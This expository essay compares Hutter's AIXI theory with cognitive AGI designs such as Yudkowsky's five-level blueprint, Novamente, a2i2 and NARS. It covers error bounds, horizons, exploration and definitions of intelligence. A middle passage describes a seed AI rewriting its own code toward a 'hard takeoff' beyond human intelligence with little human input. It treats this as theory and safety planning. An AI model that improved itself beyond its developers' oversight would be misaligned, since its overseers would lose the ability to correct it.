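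AIXI's proven error bound for sequence prediction is far weaker than that of Solomonoff's predictor, even though AIXI contains Solomonoff's method and prediction should be its easiest case. AIXI's action is a guess at the next bit, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The agent needs no other observation, because its guess and the reward together reveal the bit. For a horizon of one step, the only case Hutter could prove, AIXI makes at most a constant times 2^K errors on a computable sequence of complexity K. If K is 100 bits, 2^K is about 10^30, whereas Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 139 errors.

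The bounds differ because an error by Solomonoff's predictor rules out at least half the remaining weight, while Hutter's proof for AIXI shows only that each error rules out at least one program. Hutter strongly suspected that a much better bound exists for AIXI. In 2012, he still said the rigorous results on AIXI as a predictor were weak and limited. On the web page for his 2005 book on the theory, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he offers 100 to 500 euros for progress on such bounds.

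In all these cases, the recasting works only if the reward still measures performance on the task, whatever the agent does to earn it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI beyond sums of rewards by letting it maximise any continuous utility function of its history.

### What the designer still has to choose

A designer has to fix the possible inputs and outputs, the horizon and the universal machine before AIXI's equation gives an answer, although Hutter described AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters.

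The choice of inputs and outputs matters least. Hutter wanted the sets of possible inputs and outputs to be large and simple, such as all strings of 2^16 bits, which could encode images from a camera or for a screen. He also assumed the sets were finite, so that a best action always exists. They do not have to suit a particular game, because the environment can treat any meaningless output as a losing move. He had in mind a lifetime of about 2^32 cycles and about 2^65,536 possible combinations of input and output. An agent could never try every combination or rely on seeing the same situation twice, so it would have to generalise.

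The horizon is more important. In the two-environment example, lengthening it from one step to two reversed the first action. If the designer knows how long the agent will run, the horizon can extend to the end of its life. Usually nobody knows, partly because people run a system for longer when it does well.

A common solution is to discount the future by multiplying a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and the agent effectively plans about 100 steps ahead. Hutter objected that choosing γ only replaces one arbitrary number with another. He also considered a horizon that grows with the agent's age, noting that people aged k rarely plan more than about the next k years. In 2003 he favoured weighting the reward in cycle k by 2^(−K(k)), which makes the horizon grow faster than any computable function.

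An infinite horizon without discounting can produce absurd behaviour, although it looks simpler. In an example from Hutter's section "Immortal agents are lazy", an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent that lives 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only about 73 days of holiday. With no last day, the agent can always get a longer holiday by working longer first, so it never takes one and gets no reward. AIμ, which knows the environment, makes the same mistake.

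*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) raises another problem with long horizons. The proof that ξ approximates μ over a stretch of the future applies only when the history is much longer than that stretch. An agent planning for its whole life starts with too little history for the proof to apply. Hutter could not say whether the choice of horizon was a minor detail or a central problem for any system that plans.

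### Accurate predictions and poor actions

The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction also applies to AIXI. Along the history that the agent and its environment produce, ξ's predictions approach μ's, with the same bound on the total squared error. But AIXI chooses an action by comparing it with the alternatives, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that ξ's predictions are accurate for actions the agent doesn't take.

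In the two-environment example, suppose B is the true environment and AIXI looks only one step ahead in every cycle. It goes left because 1 is more than 0.8. Both programs correctly predict the reward of 1, so their weights don't change and the agent keeps going left forever. It predicts every reward perfectly but earns 1 per step when it could earn 4.

Looking two steps ahead is enough in this case, but the horizon needed depends on the weights. If B took 14 bits instead of 12, its weight would be 1/17, and trying right would be worthwhile only if the agent looked at least six steps ahead.

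No agent can have a guarantee for its actions as strong as Solomonoff's for predictions. Hutter gave the example of two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. The action that earns 1 forever in one environment earns 0 forever in the other, so any agent fails completely in one of them. In a less extreme example, only one 20-bit password earns a reward. The environment has a program only slightly longer than the password, but any agent may need about a million attempts to guess the password. By contrast, a predictor can expect at most about 28 errors on a sequence with a 20-bit program, leaving out the constant.

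It would be unfair to blame AIXI for such cases, so Hutter proposed a weaker standard that compares the agent with the best any agent could do from its present position. Under this standard, an agent that has fallen into a trap is not penalized further if it then acts as well as the trap allows. Hutter conjectured that AIXI's average shortfall by this standard would approach zero in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau disproved this conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

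*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simplified example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to its giving 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, one early trial of the second action raises the agent's average discounted reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will always give 0. Another trial would then be worth at most about 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent never tries again. Although it has reasoned correctly from its prior, it will receive only half the reward it could have if the second action starts giving 1 at step 101.

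The choice of universal machine can make this much worse. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can depend drastically on the machine, although Hutter had written in 2000 that it depends "slightly". They used what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as always going left, there is a machine with a very short program for an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. While the agent follows the policy, this environment fits the evidence as well as the ordinary mixture does, so its weight never falls. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. In a prediction task, it could stick with a policy that gets a third of the bits right, although random guesses would get half.

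A bad machine that makes the agent obey whenever it expects a reward above 0.001 can run any program of an ordinary machine with only about ten extra bits. Those ten bits add only about 7 to the limit on total squared error in Solomonoff induction, but in AIXI they can permanently determine the agent's behaviour.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short translations to and from some reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of that reference. Leike and Hutter's result shows that the equation alone can't guarantee good behaviour, though it doesn't show that AIXI would behave badly on a sensible machine. It also shows that Hutter's comparison with Solomonoff induction, where the choice of machine eventually stops mattering, was too optimistic.

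The problem disappears in some restricted classes of environment. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, and its horizon keeps growing, its performance approaches the best possible. It can recover from any mistake, and it has an ever longer future in which to use what it learns.

For other environments, researchers have added exploration to AIXI. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, then picks again. The agent repeatedly picks the true environment, so it keeps returning to the best policy for that environment and meets the standard that AIXI fails.

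Exploring that much is dangerous, however. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, an agent guaranteed to meet this standard in every computable environment must keep trying everything. With probability 1, it eventually either destroys itself or loses any regular opportunity to do so. For an agent in the real world, losing that opportunity would mean a severe loss of abilities. The researchers concluded that AIXI's decision to stop exploring seems reasonable.

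## What the cognitive blueprints proposed to build

The cognitive blueprints describe an agent's inner workings, so they are far longer than AIXI's one-line definition, which leaves those workings out. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky tried to explain why a mind needs each of its parts. He called his theory deliberative general intelligence, after the kind of thinking people do when they talk a problem through in their heads. On this theory, deliberation depends on many subsystems that do different internal jobs and cannot work without one another.

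### Five levels

The theory divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one below. The last column of the table uses a simulated world of billiard balls, which Yudkowsky proposed as a first environment for an AI.

| Level | What it contains | Where the content comes from | In the billiards world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and data structures, the counterpart of neurons | Programmers write it | Numbers for each ball's position, size and colour |
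| Sensory modalities | Systems like sight and hearing, which detect features and create mental images | Programmers design them | Seeing a moving ball as the same ball throughout |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns in long-term memory | The AI learns them from experience | "Red" |
| Thoughts | Structures of concepts that build or change a mental image | The AI invents them for the occasion | "The red ball is gigantic" |
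| Deliberation | Series of thoughts that explain, predict, discover, plan or design | Each thought gives rise to others | Working out why one red ball is small |

Yudkowsky thought that the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high level directly, without the levels beneath it. He illustrated this with a research team that does not know how a processor adds. A processor adds two 32-bit numbers by applying a few rules to their bits. The team instead records each sum as a separate fact, such as "21 plus 16 is 37", and would need about 18 billion billion entries to cover every pair.

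Yudkowsky believed that AI researchers had done something similar with semantic networks, which store knowledge as links between named tokens. If someone replaced all the names with random codes, nothing in the network would show whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". A mind with mental images does not need to store many such facts. Anyone who pictures a route from A through B to C can see that a traveller at C has already passed through B, without having memorised a rule. He admitted that the comparison with addition was partly unfair and did not prove that missing levels had caused AI's real difficulties.

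### Code and senses

Much of Yudkowsky's advice about code concerns what to leave out of it. Programmers normally work out how to solve a problem and then write down the steps. He warned that this habit produces a program for the problems its programmers had in mind, while the goal is a mind that can solve others. He thought programmers should write the senses and other basic systems, and the AI should acquire its knowledge and skills by learning.

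Yudkowsky also did not want the programmers to copy the brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in under a second takes fewer than 200 steps in sequence, although vast numbers of neurons work on each step together. Computers take far more steps per second but do far less at once. The brain might recall a relevant memory by comparing the present scene with every stored memory simultaneously. This would take too much computation on a computer, so he suggested storing similar memories in the same place. This method might miss connections that seem obvious to a person, and the AI would have to compensate with longer chains of reasoning.

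A sensory modality detects features in layers. In human sight, early layers find local contrasts, and later ones find edges, motion and whole objects. Yudkowsky's design also requires "feature controllers", which work in the opposite direction and turn a general instruction into a detailed mental image. To produce an image of a red lemon, they have to change the colour but keep the lemon's shape, texture and shading, because painting every point the same red would leave a flat, lemon-shaped patch.

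Yudkowsky used colour vision to work out what a modality should detect. The colours of natural surfaces vary in roughly five to seven independent ways, so an eye with three kinds of colour receptor cannot tell them all apart. Natural light varies in only three ways: between bright and dim, yellow and blue, and red and green. The psychologist Roger Shepard had argued that three kinds of receptor are just enough to correct for these changes, so that an object looks the same colour at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a modality's main function is to recognise the same thing under different conditions.

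For an early AI, Yudkowsky suggested modalities for billiard balls, a 100-by-100 Go board and program code, in order of difficulty. With a good modality for code, the AI would perceive a recursive program for the Fibonacci numbers and one that uses a loop as the same algorithm. He advised against starting with human-like vision, because much of its complexity goes into reconstructing solid objects from the light that reaches the eye. In a simulated world, the programmers could give the AI accurate data about the objects directly. He still called this a dangerous step, because it departs from biology and removes a source of complexity that might matter.

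### How the AI would form a concept

The simplest concept in the paper is "red". The AI plays a game in which it must find the objects that open a lock. After some successes and failures, a background process detects that the objects that worked have similar colours. The AI stores the centre and spread of this colour cluster as a new concept. It can then recognise a red object by comparing its colour with the cluster, and it can imagine something as red by sending the central colour to the feature controllers.

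The stored pattern must both recognise things and change mental images, it must combine with other concepts, and the AI must be able to learn it with a practical amount of computation. Yudkowsky thought that meeting all three requirements at once was the fundamental challenge of building a system that learns concepts. He offered clustering as a partial answer, but it works only for features that a modality already detects.

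"Five" is harder because the AI may have no feature for number. Yudkowsky proposed that it build the concept from simpler ones:

1. From handling objects, the AI learns that they do not appear or vanish on their own.
2. By putting pegs in holes, it learns to pair objects one to one, since a peg cannot fill two holes.
3. It learns to check whether a pairing is complete, with nothing left over on either side.
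4. In a later task, it finds that every correct answer pairs completely with the same remembered group. It stores that group as its example of "five".

To test a new group, the AI pairs the group's members with those of the remembered example and checks for leftovers. It can form new concepts by changing which leftovers it allows. Allowing them only in the new group gives the concept "at least five", and allowing them only in the example gives "at most five".

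A programmer could write a counter for billiard balls in a few lines of code, but it would not count groups of balls, sounds or the AI's own thoughts unless the programmer had provided for each case. The AI could not take the counter apart to make related concepts, and a random change to the code would probably break it. Yudkowsky accepted that the learned version would need far more computation.

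He wanted to teach such concepts through a graded series of small tasks. In one format, the AI has to choose correctly at ten "gates" in a row. With two options at each gate, guessing would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. He also anticipated that an AI might learn the wrong rule. If it needs about the same time to process each ball, it could pass the test for "five" with the concept "things it takes about 20 milliseconds to understand". Psychologists had already been misled in a similar way by infants who seemed to respond to the number of objects in a display but were responding to the total length of the objects' outlines. The proposal therefore depends on careful teaching as well as on the design of the mind. He gives no estimate in the paper of how many tasks the AI would need.

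### How a thought changes a mental image

Yudkowsky's main example of concepts at work is the phrase "triangular light bulb". When he tried to picture one, he saw a glass pyramid with smooth edges. He reconstructed the process roughly as follows:

1. The phrase applies "triangular" to "light bulb", so the mind alters a bulb and does not alter a triangle to make it more like a bulb.
2. Past use of "triangular" has linked it to shape, so the bulb's shape changes, and not its colour.
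3. A triangle is flat and a bulb is solid. The mind tries concepts related to "triangle", and "pyramid" fits best.
4. The visual modality fills in the image, starting with the overall form and ending with the details. The image keeps what the mind knows about bulbs, including that they are made of glass.
5. A glass pyramid has sharp edges, which people learn to avoid. The system that reacts to real sharp glass reacts to the imagined glass too, and the mind smooths the edges.

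He estimated that all this took less than a second. He noticed the two conflicts, but he could only guess how his mind had chosen shape or found the pyramid. The example still shows why he wanted levels beneath the words. A program that stores "light bulb" only as a token can't change the bulb's shape or smooth its edges.

Yudkowsky called the processes that suggest thoughts "sequiturs". Other processes test whether a suggestion is worth pursuing. If the AI believes that all red balls are gigantic and then sees a small red one, the conflict takes over its attention and leads it to ask about the cause. He called a question a "thought magnet" because it attracts possible answers, and a goal an "action magnet". If no answer comes, the AI can move on. An AI that could also form concepts about its own thoughts might escape from a paradox such as "This sentence is false" by recognising that its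 reasoning was going in circles. He added that nobody would know whether this worked until someone tried it.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI could deliberate by combining concepts directly, without the silent sentences that humans seem to rely on. He thought real conversation with people might come much later in its development.

### Tying the model to the world

Yudkowsky distinguished four increasingly strong ways to bind a mental model to reality. A sensory binding is a correspondence between the model and the world, such as when the AI represents a ball on the left and there is a ball on the left. This binding is the easiest to claim falsely, because the correspondence may exist only in the programmer's mind. A predictive binding lets the AI correctly forecast what it will sense next. A decisive binding lets it forecast the results of several available actions and choose the best. A manipulative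 binding lets it start from a desired result and invent a series of actions that leads there.

The difference between choosing and inventing matters when there are too many actions to check. An AI can consider twenty possible moves one by one, but it can't consider every angle and speed at which it might strike a ball, so it has to reason backwards from where the ball should go. AIXI doesn't need to do this, because it has unlimited computation and evaluates every possible sequence of actions.

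On goals, the two theories are closer than their other differences suggest. Yudkowsky adopted the standard formula from decision theory:

total value of an event = its own value + Σ (probability of each later event × that event's own value)

The later events include indirect consequences. Like AIXI, the AI chooses the action with the highest expected value, but it assigns value to the events its goals describe rather than to a reward signal. Subgoals save it from repeating the whole calculation. If reaching B usually leads to something valuable, the AI can look for ways to reach B and temporarily ignore the rest of the chain. It must still check for exceptions and side effects, and it needs to know causes as well as correlations. For example, a rooster's crow is good evidence that the sun will rise soon, but making the rooster crow will not make the sun rise.

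### Starting from a primitive but complete mind

Yudkowsky expected AI to develop in the opposite order from natural intelligence. Evolution could not plan for general intelligence, which came only after elaborate senses and instincts that were each useful for their own reasons. AI designers can plan the whole system first and build crude versions of all the necessary parts, which together make a "complete but imbecilic mind". Whatever intelligence this mind has can then help to improve the parts.

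At first it would help very little. The AI could work only on small components for which the programmers had supplied a clear measure of performance. Yudkowsky described four stages in its understanding of its own code:

1. The AI can rewrite code without changing the algorithm, as an ordinary optimising compiler does.
2. It understands the purpose of a piece of code well enough to see what two different implementations have in common.
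3. It can connect an algorithm to a simple measure of usefulness, such as how fast it retrieves a concept, and so invent and test alternatives.
4. It can connect its idea of intelligence to its own thinking and source code, and add a new kind of mental process.

A system that can invent an algorithm can't necessarily invent a better one than its programmers could, and Yudkowsky stressed that self-improvement would not be an easy way to obtain intelligence.

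He expected the later stages to differ from any earlier kind of progress. Human knowledge has grown faster and faster, but the brains that produce it have stayed much the same. In a seed AI, each improvement could also make the improver more capable. The process would continue only if each improvement revealed enough new ones to reach the next, which he compared to a row of dominoes. He did not know how much intelligence would start this process or how fast it would go. His argument that AI would not stop at the human level is stronger, because it requires only that the limits on machines do not happen to match the abilities of one recent species. It does not establish when a machine would pass that level.

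The milestones Yudkowsky listed in August 2001 show the work involved more clearly. Once the parts had together produced their first choreographed thought, the project would follow three tracks. In the first, programmers would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, then delete it and place the AI in a world where forming the symbol again would be useful. The last step, forming the general concept of number without help, would be extremely difficult. In the second, fixed thoughts would gain blanks that the AI could fill in, and eventually become as flexible as sentences. In the third, the AI would progress from a single planned trigger for a thought to real sequences of thoughts.

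He guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe about midway along these tracks. The list omitted memory, the sensory modalities and much else that had to exist before the first milestone. He also assumed that simpler self-improving rules would run in the background, like those in AI researcher Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which modified its own problem-solving rules.

Once the AI had general intelligence, it would rewrite itself in machine code, and the programmers' work would become more like teaching. Yudkowsky defined a "hard takeoff" as self-improvement that takes the AI well beyond human intelligence with little further human input. He thought the takeoff would probably begin after the AI had human-like intelligence but before it equalled people. For safety, he wanted to assume that the takeoff could begin much earlier. The structure that kept the AI Friendly therefore had to be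 complete before the AI rewrote itself in machine code or became creative in modelling itself. He believed he knew how to build a system sufficient for a takeoff, but he did not know how much of that system was necessary, so he could not rule out a takeoff from a simpler one.

### Novamente and Voss's a2i2

Novamente grew out of Goertzel's "psynet" model, which treats the mind as a complex, self-organising system. Goertzel and Pennachin describe general intelligence loosely as the ability to solve varied problems in varied settings and to learn to solve new kinds of problem, with some self-understanding and self-control. Goertzel's shorter definition was the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments.

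In Novamente, all the methods share one store of knowledge. Its basic units are "atoms", which are nodes and the links between them. Larger patterns of atoms that act together are called "maps". Programs called "mind agents" carry out the system's cognitive processes by creating and changing atoms, while a "Mind OS" runs the agents and allocates computing resources. These processes include probabilistic inference, attention control, procedure learning, a search for patterns in data, and language processing. Each method can immediately use the others' conclusions, and Goertzel and Pennachin hoped this would let the combination achieve more than a collection of separate programs.

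A quarter of the design had been built, as a C++ program for clusters of Linux computers. Biomind, a start-up, used it to combine data on genes and proteins with information from biological databases. Goertzel and Pennachin planned to finish the engineering and then teach the system, through interaction, to answer questions and organise data. The working part was therefore a data analysis tool, and its results could not show whether the complete design would think.

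Peter Voss, the entrepreneur whose estimate of the field Goertzel reported, called his system a2i2. He defined intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, with more complex and unfamiliar situations requiring more of it. In a2i2, several neural-network-style learning algorithms share one flexible network of data. Researchers had used many of these algorithms before, but only separately. The system was still under development, and Voss proposed sample domains for its first tests.

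Voss also influenced Yudkowsky, who borrowed his picture of a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes. Improving at chess raises one spike and leaves the rest of the surface unchanged, but a gain in learning or self-improvement raises the whole surface. Both men therefore concentrated on general learning, though Voss's design has a single network while Yudkowsky's has five levels.

### NARS

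In Goertzel and Pennachin's volume, Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has fixed computing power, may receive new tasks with deadlines at any time, and must accept any knowledge or question it can express. Wang rejected the idea that solving hard problems makes a system intelligent. A calculator, however reliable, is unintelligent by his definition because it does not learn and its designers have given it everything it needs. AIXI meets the definition only in part, since it learns from experience but has unlimited computing time.

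Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, consists of a formal language, rules of inference, a memory and a method for choosing what to think about next. A typical statement is "raven → bird", meaning that a raven is a kind of bird. Each statement has two numbers that summarise the evidence for it:

frequency f = w⁺/w and confidence c = w/(w + k)

Here w is the total amount of evidence, w⁺ is the part that supports the statement, and k is a constant, normally 1. Nine pieces of evidence that all support the statement give a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. Confidence approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it, so the system can always revise a belief.

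Suppose NARS starts from statements that each have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. From "ravens are birds" and "birds are animals", it deduces that ravens are animals, with a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. From "ravens are birds" and "ravens fly", it can also infer by induction that birds fly, but with a confidence of only 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. If swans independently lead to the same conclusion, NARS adds the evidence from both, and the confidence rises to about 0.62. A penguin would then lower the frequency, whereas in ordinary logic it would cause a contradiction.

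NARS works in short cycles. It picks a concept, then a task and a piece of knowledge stored with that concept. It applies a rule that fits them, stores the results and adjusts the priorities of what it used. Items with a high priority are more likely to be picked. When a store is full, NARS forgets the item with the lowest priority. It reports the best answer it has found so far and may improve on it later. The same question can get a different answer the second time, because other tasks have changed the priorities in between.

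NARS was further along than Yudkowsky's design because Wang had implemented its logic in a working program, but it was much narrower. It had no senses of its own, and Wang allowed for separate modules to handle perception and action.

NARS conflicts with Yudkowsky's theory on two basic points, the first of which is the meaning of concepts. In NARS, a term gets its meaning from its relations to other terms, which is what Yudkowsky criticised in semantic networks. Wang could answer that these relations come from the system's own experience and keep changing, whereas a programmer writes the links in a traditional network. This answers the complaint that the knowledge is second-hand, but not Yudkowsky's complaint that the terms have nothing beneath them, such as a mental image of a raven. How much that matters depends on whether experience in the form of statements is rich enough to learn from,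 and neither author had a system that could settle the question.

Wang and Yudkowsky also disagreed about self-modification, which was the purpose of Yudkowsky's design. Wang called complete self-modification an illusion, because some fixed rules must always govern how a system changes. His system, NARS, could revise all its beliefs but not its inference rules or control method. He wrote that it was easy to let a program modify its own source code but hard to do it right. He might let a later version of NARS learn to change its rules and control method too, but only once ordinary learning worked well.

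### The evidence, and what became of the projects

Yudkowsky drew his evidence mainly from other sciences. He took from evolutionary psychology the argument that people share the same basic mental machinery. If an eye needed five independent genes and each occurred in 20% of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. The parts of a complex organ therefore have to be nearly universal, and he applied the same reasoning to the mind. He concluded that AI researchers should study what all humans have in common rather than what makes some of them smarter than others.

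Neuroscience gave some support to his account of mental images. In cats, about ten million nerve fibres run from the visual cortex back to an earlier stage of vision, while about one million run forward. Brain scans also show activity in the primary visual cortex when people imagine something. Both findings fit his feature controllers, but he acknowledged that his own theory required the controllers and that neuroscientists had no agreed explanation for the feedback. He used introspection only to illustrate ideas. In the acknowledgements, he credited the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou with being first to publish one of the theory's foundations, the idea that concepts are built from perception and combine to form mental images.

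This evidence concerns how humans think, and a machine might not need to think the way they do. Yudkowsky's most direct argument that a machine needs senses was that AI without them had failed. He conceded that this argument was too general, since AI without two legs had also failed. That leaves his account of what senses do for concepts, which only a working system could test. He called the paper "descriptive rather than constructive" and intended to start building as soon as the Singularity Institute had the money.

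The other authors relied more on software. Wang had a running program whose behaviour followed from his definition of intelligence, including its tolerance of conflicting beliefs. Goertzel and Pennachin had a partial system with a commercial use, and Voss had a prototype. These programs showed that particular mechanisms could run, but none had displayed general intelligence.

The Singularity Institute never built Yudkowsky's design, and he later rejected it. Goertzel and his colleagues released part of Novamente's code in 2008 as the basis of OpenCog, an open-source project with the same goal. Wang continued to develop NARS, which also has an open-source version, OpenNARS. Voss used his technology in a business that automated customer service calls.

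## Is intelligence one principle or many parts?

Hutter and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for the same book but disagreed about the nature of intelligence. Hutter thought one short formula could define it, while Yudkowsky thought the search for a single essence of intelligence was central to AI's past failures.

### Hutter's argument for one formula

Hutter listed a dozen aspects of intelligence, including creativity, deduction, language and survival, and thought it would be difficult to write a formal definition covering all of them. He claimed instead that most of these abilities, and perhaps all of them, amount to maximising some utility, a number that measures how well the agent has achieved its goal. An animal's goal is to survive and spread, for example, and an AI system's goal should be to be useful to people. If the claim is right, a theory of goal-driven agents is a theory of intelligence.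 The agent usually doesn't know its environment, so Hutter gave it the universal prior, and the result is AIXI's equation.

Hutter wanted a definition before a design because he thought computing power alone would not solve AI. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess is trivial, since a program can check every possible game. But driving a car or surviving in the wild is still hard, because nobody has stated exactly what the problem is. He offered AIXI as a way of stating it.

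Most of this argument depends on the claim about utility, which is easy to accept because any behaviour maximises some utility. An agent that does nothing, for instance, maximises a utility that rewards doing nothing. Stating chess, conversation and survival in the same notation therefore doesn't show that the same process produces all three.

Some goals also have no best policy, as with Hutter's immortal agent, which always gains by putting off its holiday. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* therefore requires the utility to be continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have almost the same utility. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is always continuous, so ordinary versions of AIXI avoid the problem.

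### Yudkowsky's argument against it

Yudkowsky started from the opposite claim: "intelligence is the complex expression of a complex set of principles." He compared the subsystems of a mind to organs, which depend on one another. The heart contributes to hunting only indirectly, by supplying oxygen to the rest of the body, but a person without one would die rather than just hunt slightly less well.

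Yudkowsky called the search for a single underlying process "physics envy". Physicists win Nobel Prizes for finding a simple layer beneath complicated phenomena. AI researchers already know the bottom layer of their systems, which is ones and zeros, and have to build something interesting out of it. Quantum electrodynamics describes the atoms in a bicycle, but someone building a bicycle still has to work out which atoms to use and where to put them. Yudkowsky also quoted Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who compared the study of organisms to reverse engineering and argued that evolution has no particular tendency to build things that work on simple, general principles.

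Yudkowsky blamed physics envy for a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly tested a single idea as the key to intelligence, then discarded it when it fell short. Lenat's EURISKO had achieved unusual results with self-modifying rules, yet later systems hardly used the technique, even for small jobs such as tuning parameters. The methods that did spread, such as neural networks and search trees, work without the other parts of a mind. In Yudkowsky's view, this made them useful for many problems but not generally intelligent.

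He also worried that designers would leave out parts that only looked irrelevant, such as the brain region that recognises faces. Studies of patients with brain damage suggested that people also use this region to become expert at other fine visual distinctions, even though it seems like a human peculiarity of no use to an early AI.

This history shows that no single idea had been enough on the computers of the time, but it does not show that a combination would have worked. Yudkowsky himself did not think that "supersystems" were the key to AI either. He thought that a mind needs the right parts doing the right things, and that complexity for its own sake is worse than useless. This qualification is sensible, but it makes his theory hard to test, because anyone can explain the failure of a complicated design by saying it had the wrong parts.

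Later progress counts somewhat against him. Large language models acquire a wide range of abilities from one main training objective, predicting the next piece of text. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, treats this training as a limited approximation of universal compression and suggests adding explicit planning to turn the predictor into a general agent. But a simple training rule can produce a complicated mind, as natural selection did. The success of language models shows that designers can get far without specifying the parts in advance, but the trained system may still have specialised parts.

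### A standard and a mechanism

In a paragraph headed "Elegance", Hutter disagreed in theory with researchers who think that intelligence comes from combining many methods with a lot of explicit knowledge. His reason was that AIXI is simple and "seems to serve all needs". He partly agreed with them in practice, writing that designers should save computation by supplying special-purpose algorithms from the beginning, probably including many that simplify the system's inputs and outputs. Such algorithms would perform some of the functions of Yudkowsky's sensory modalities.

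Much of the conflict disappears if AIXI is a standard for judging agents and the blueprint describes a mechanism. Hutter's formula ranks agents by their expected reward, regardless of how they work inside, while Yudkowsky described the inner workings of a mind. A mind with his five levels and an enormous table of stored answers would rank equally if they always chose the same actions. *From AGI to ASI* compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not directly tell an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine. This comparison is very close to Yudkowsky's bicycle. It also suggests that AIXI could serve as a benchmark, since thermodynamics sets a maximum efficiency that engineers can compare their engines with.

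The two men still disagreed about how to do research. Hutter thought a formal theory was often a great step towards solving a problem, even if nobody could compute its answers. Yudkowsky thought researchers who looked for a simple theory would stop noticing most of the mind.

Hutter came closest to Yudkowsky's view when he wrote about evolution. He discussed Ω, a number whose first n binary digits compactly encode the answers to 2ⁿ undecidable problems. No program can compute these digits in any predictable amount of time. Hutter speculated that evolution might have put something similar into human genes, where it guides our reasoning. In that case, intelligence "could be something complicated", and nobody could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple definition of it. The comparison with Ω is far-fetched, because there is no sign that evolution has solved undecidable problems. But the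 conclusion would still hold if our genes only contained a large amount of useful information that would take a very long time to rediscover.

AIXI could also acquire many parts after it started. Hutter noted that its first observation could contain any amount of knowledge, including special-purpose algorithms, and that AIXI would soon use this knowledge. He conceded that it would then be cheating to say that nobody had given AIXI such algorithms, because the line between building it and training it is not sharp.

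### Definitions of intelligence

Hutter defined intelligence as a way of comparing policies. A policy p is at least as intelligent as a policy p′ if

V(p, h) ≥ V(p′, h) for every history h

where V is the total reward that the universal prior predicts from that point to the horizon. AIXI maximises V after every history, so no policy ranks above it. Many other pairs of policies have no ranking at all. If one program is better at chess openings and another at endgames, neither is at least as good after every history. Hutter himself asked how useful the definition would be for comparing agents of intermediate intelligence.

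In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replaced this comparison with a single score. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent's policy, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment from the start, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights sum to at most 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. The score uses only one value per environment, so it can rank any two agents.

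An agent's score depends mostly on how well it does in simple environments. Suppose it averages 0.9 in an environment with a 3-bit program and 0.2 in one with a 5-bit program. The first result adds 0.9/8, or 0.1125, to its score, and the second adds 0.2/32, or 0.00625. Raising the second result to a perfect 1 would add only 0.025.

Goertzel's definition, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, emphasises the hard cases instead. A post in the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, evidently by Goertzel because the writer calls this definition "my own", plays down the difference. It argues that theorists can treat any definition in much the same way if it describes intelligence as a system maximising some quantity while interacting with its environment. With enough computing power, an agent like AIXI could maximise whichever quantity they chose. Another post in the archive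 accepts that there is a general problem of intelligence but calls it unsolvable without infinite resources. A finite system will always be better at some complex goals than at others. This suggests that one principle may be enough for an ideal agent, while real agents have to specialise.

Wang disagreed more fundamentally. He defined intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, so in his view an agent with unlimited resources is solving a different problem.

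| Definition | What makes an agent more intelligent | Does it include limits on computing? | Where AIXI ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter's order relation | At least as much expected reward after every history | No | No agent ranks above it |
| Legg and Hutter's score | More expected reward, averaged over environments | No | First, on its own universal machine |
| Goertzel | Achieving more complex goals in more complex environments | No | Near the top, if its reward measures these goals |
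| Wang | Adapting better with too little knowledge and too few resources | Yes | It meets the definition only in part |
| Yudkowsky | Modelling, predicting and manipulating reality | No, though his design depends on them | He did not rank it |

The dispute over whether intelligence is one principle or many parts is partly about these definitions. Anyone who judges an agent only by its results can accept AIXI as the ideal, but Wang also considers the knowledge and resources the agent had.

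### Heaven and Hell

Hutter's main claim was a conjecture that AIXI is "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn to solve problems in significantly fewer cycles. He could not prove it, and his own HeavenHell example shows that the most natural version is false.

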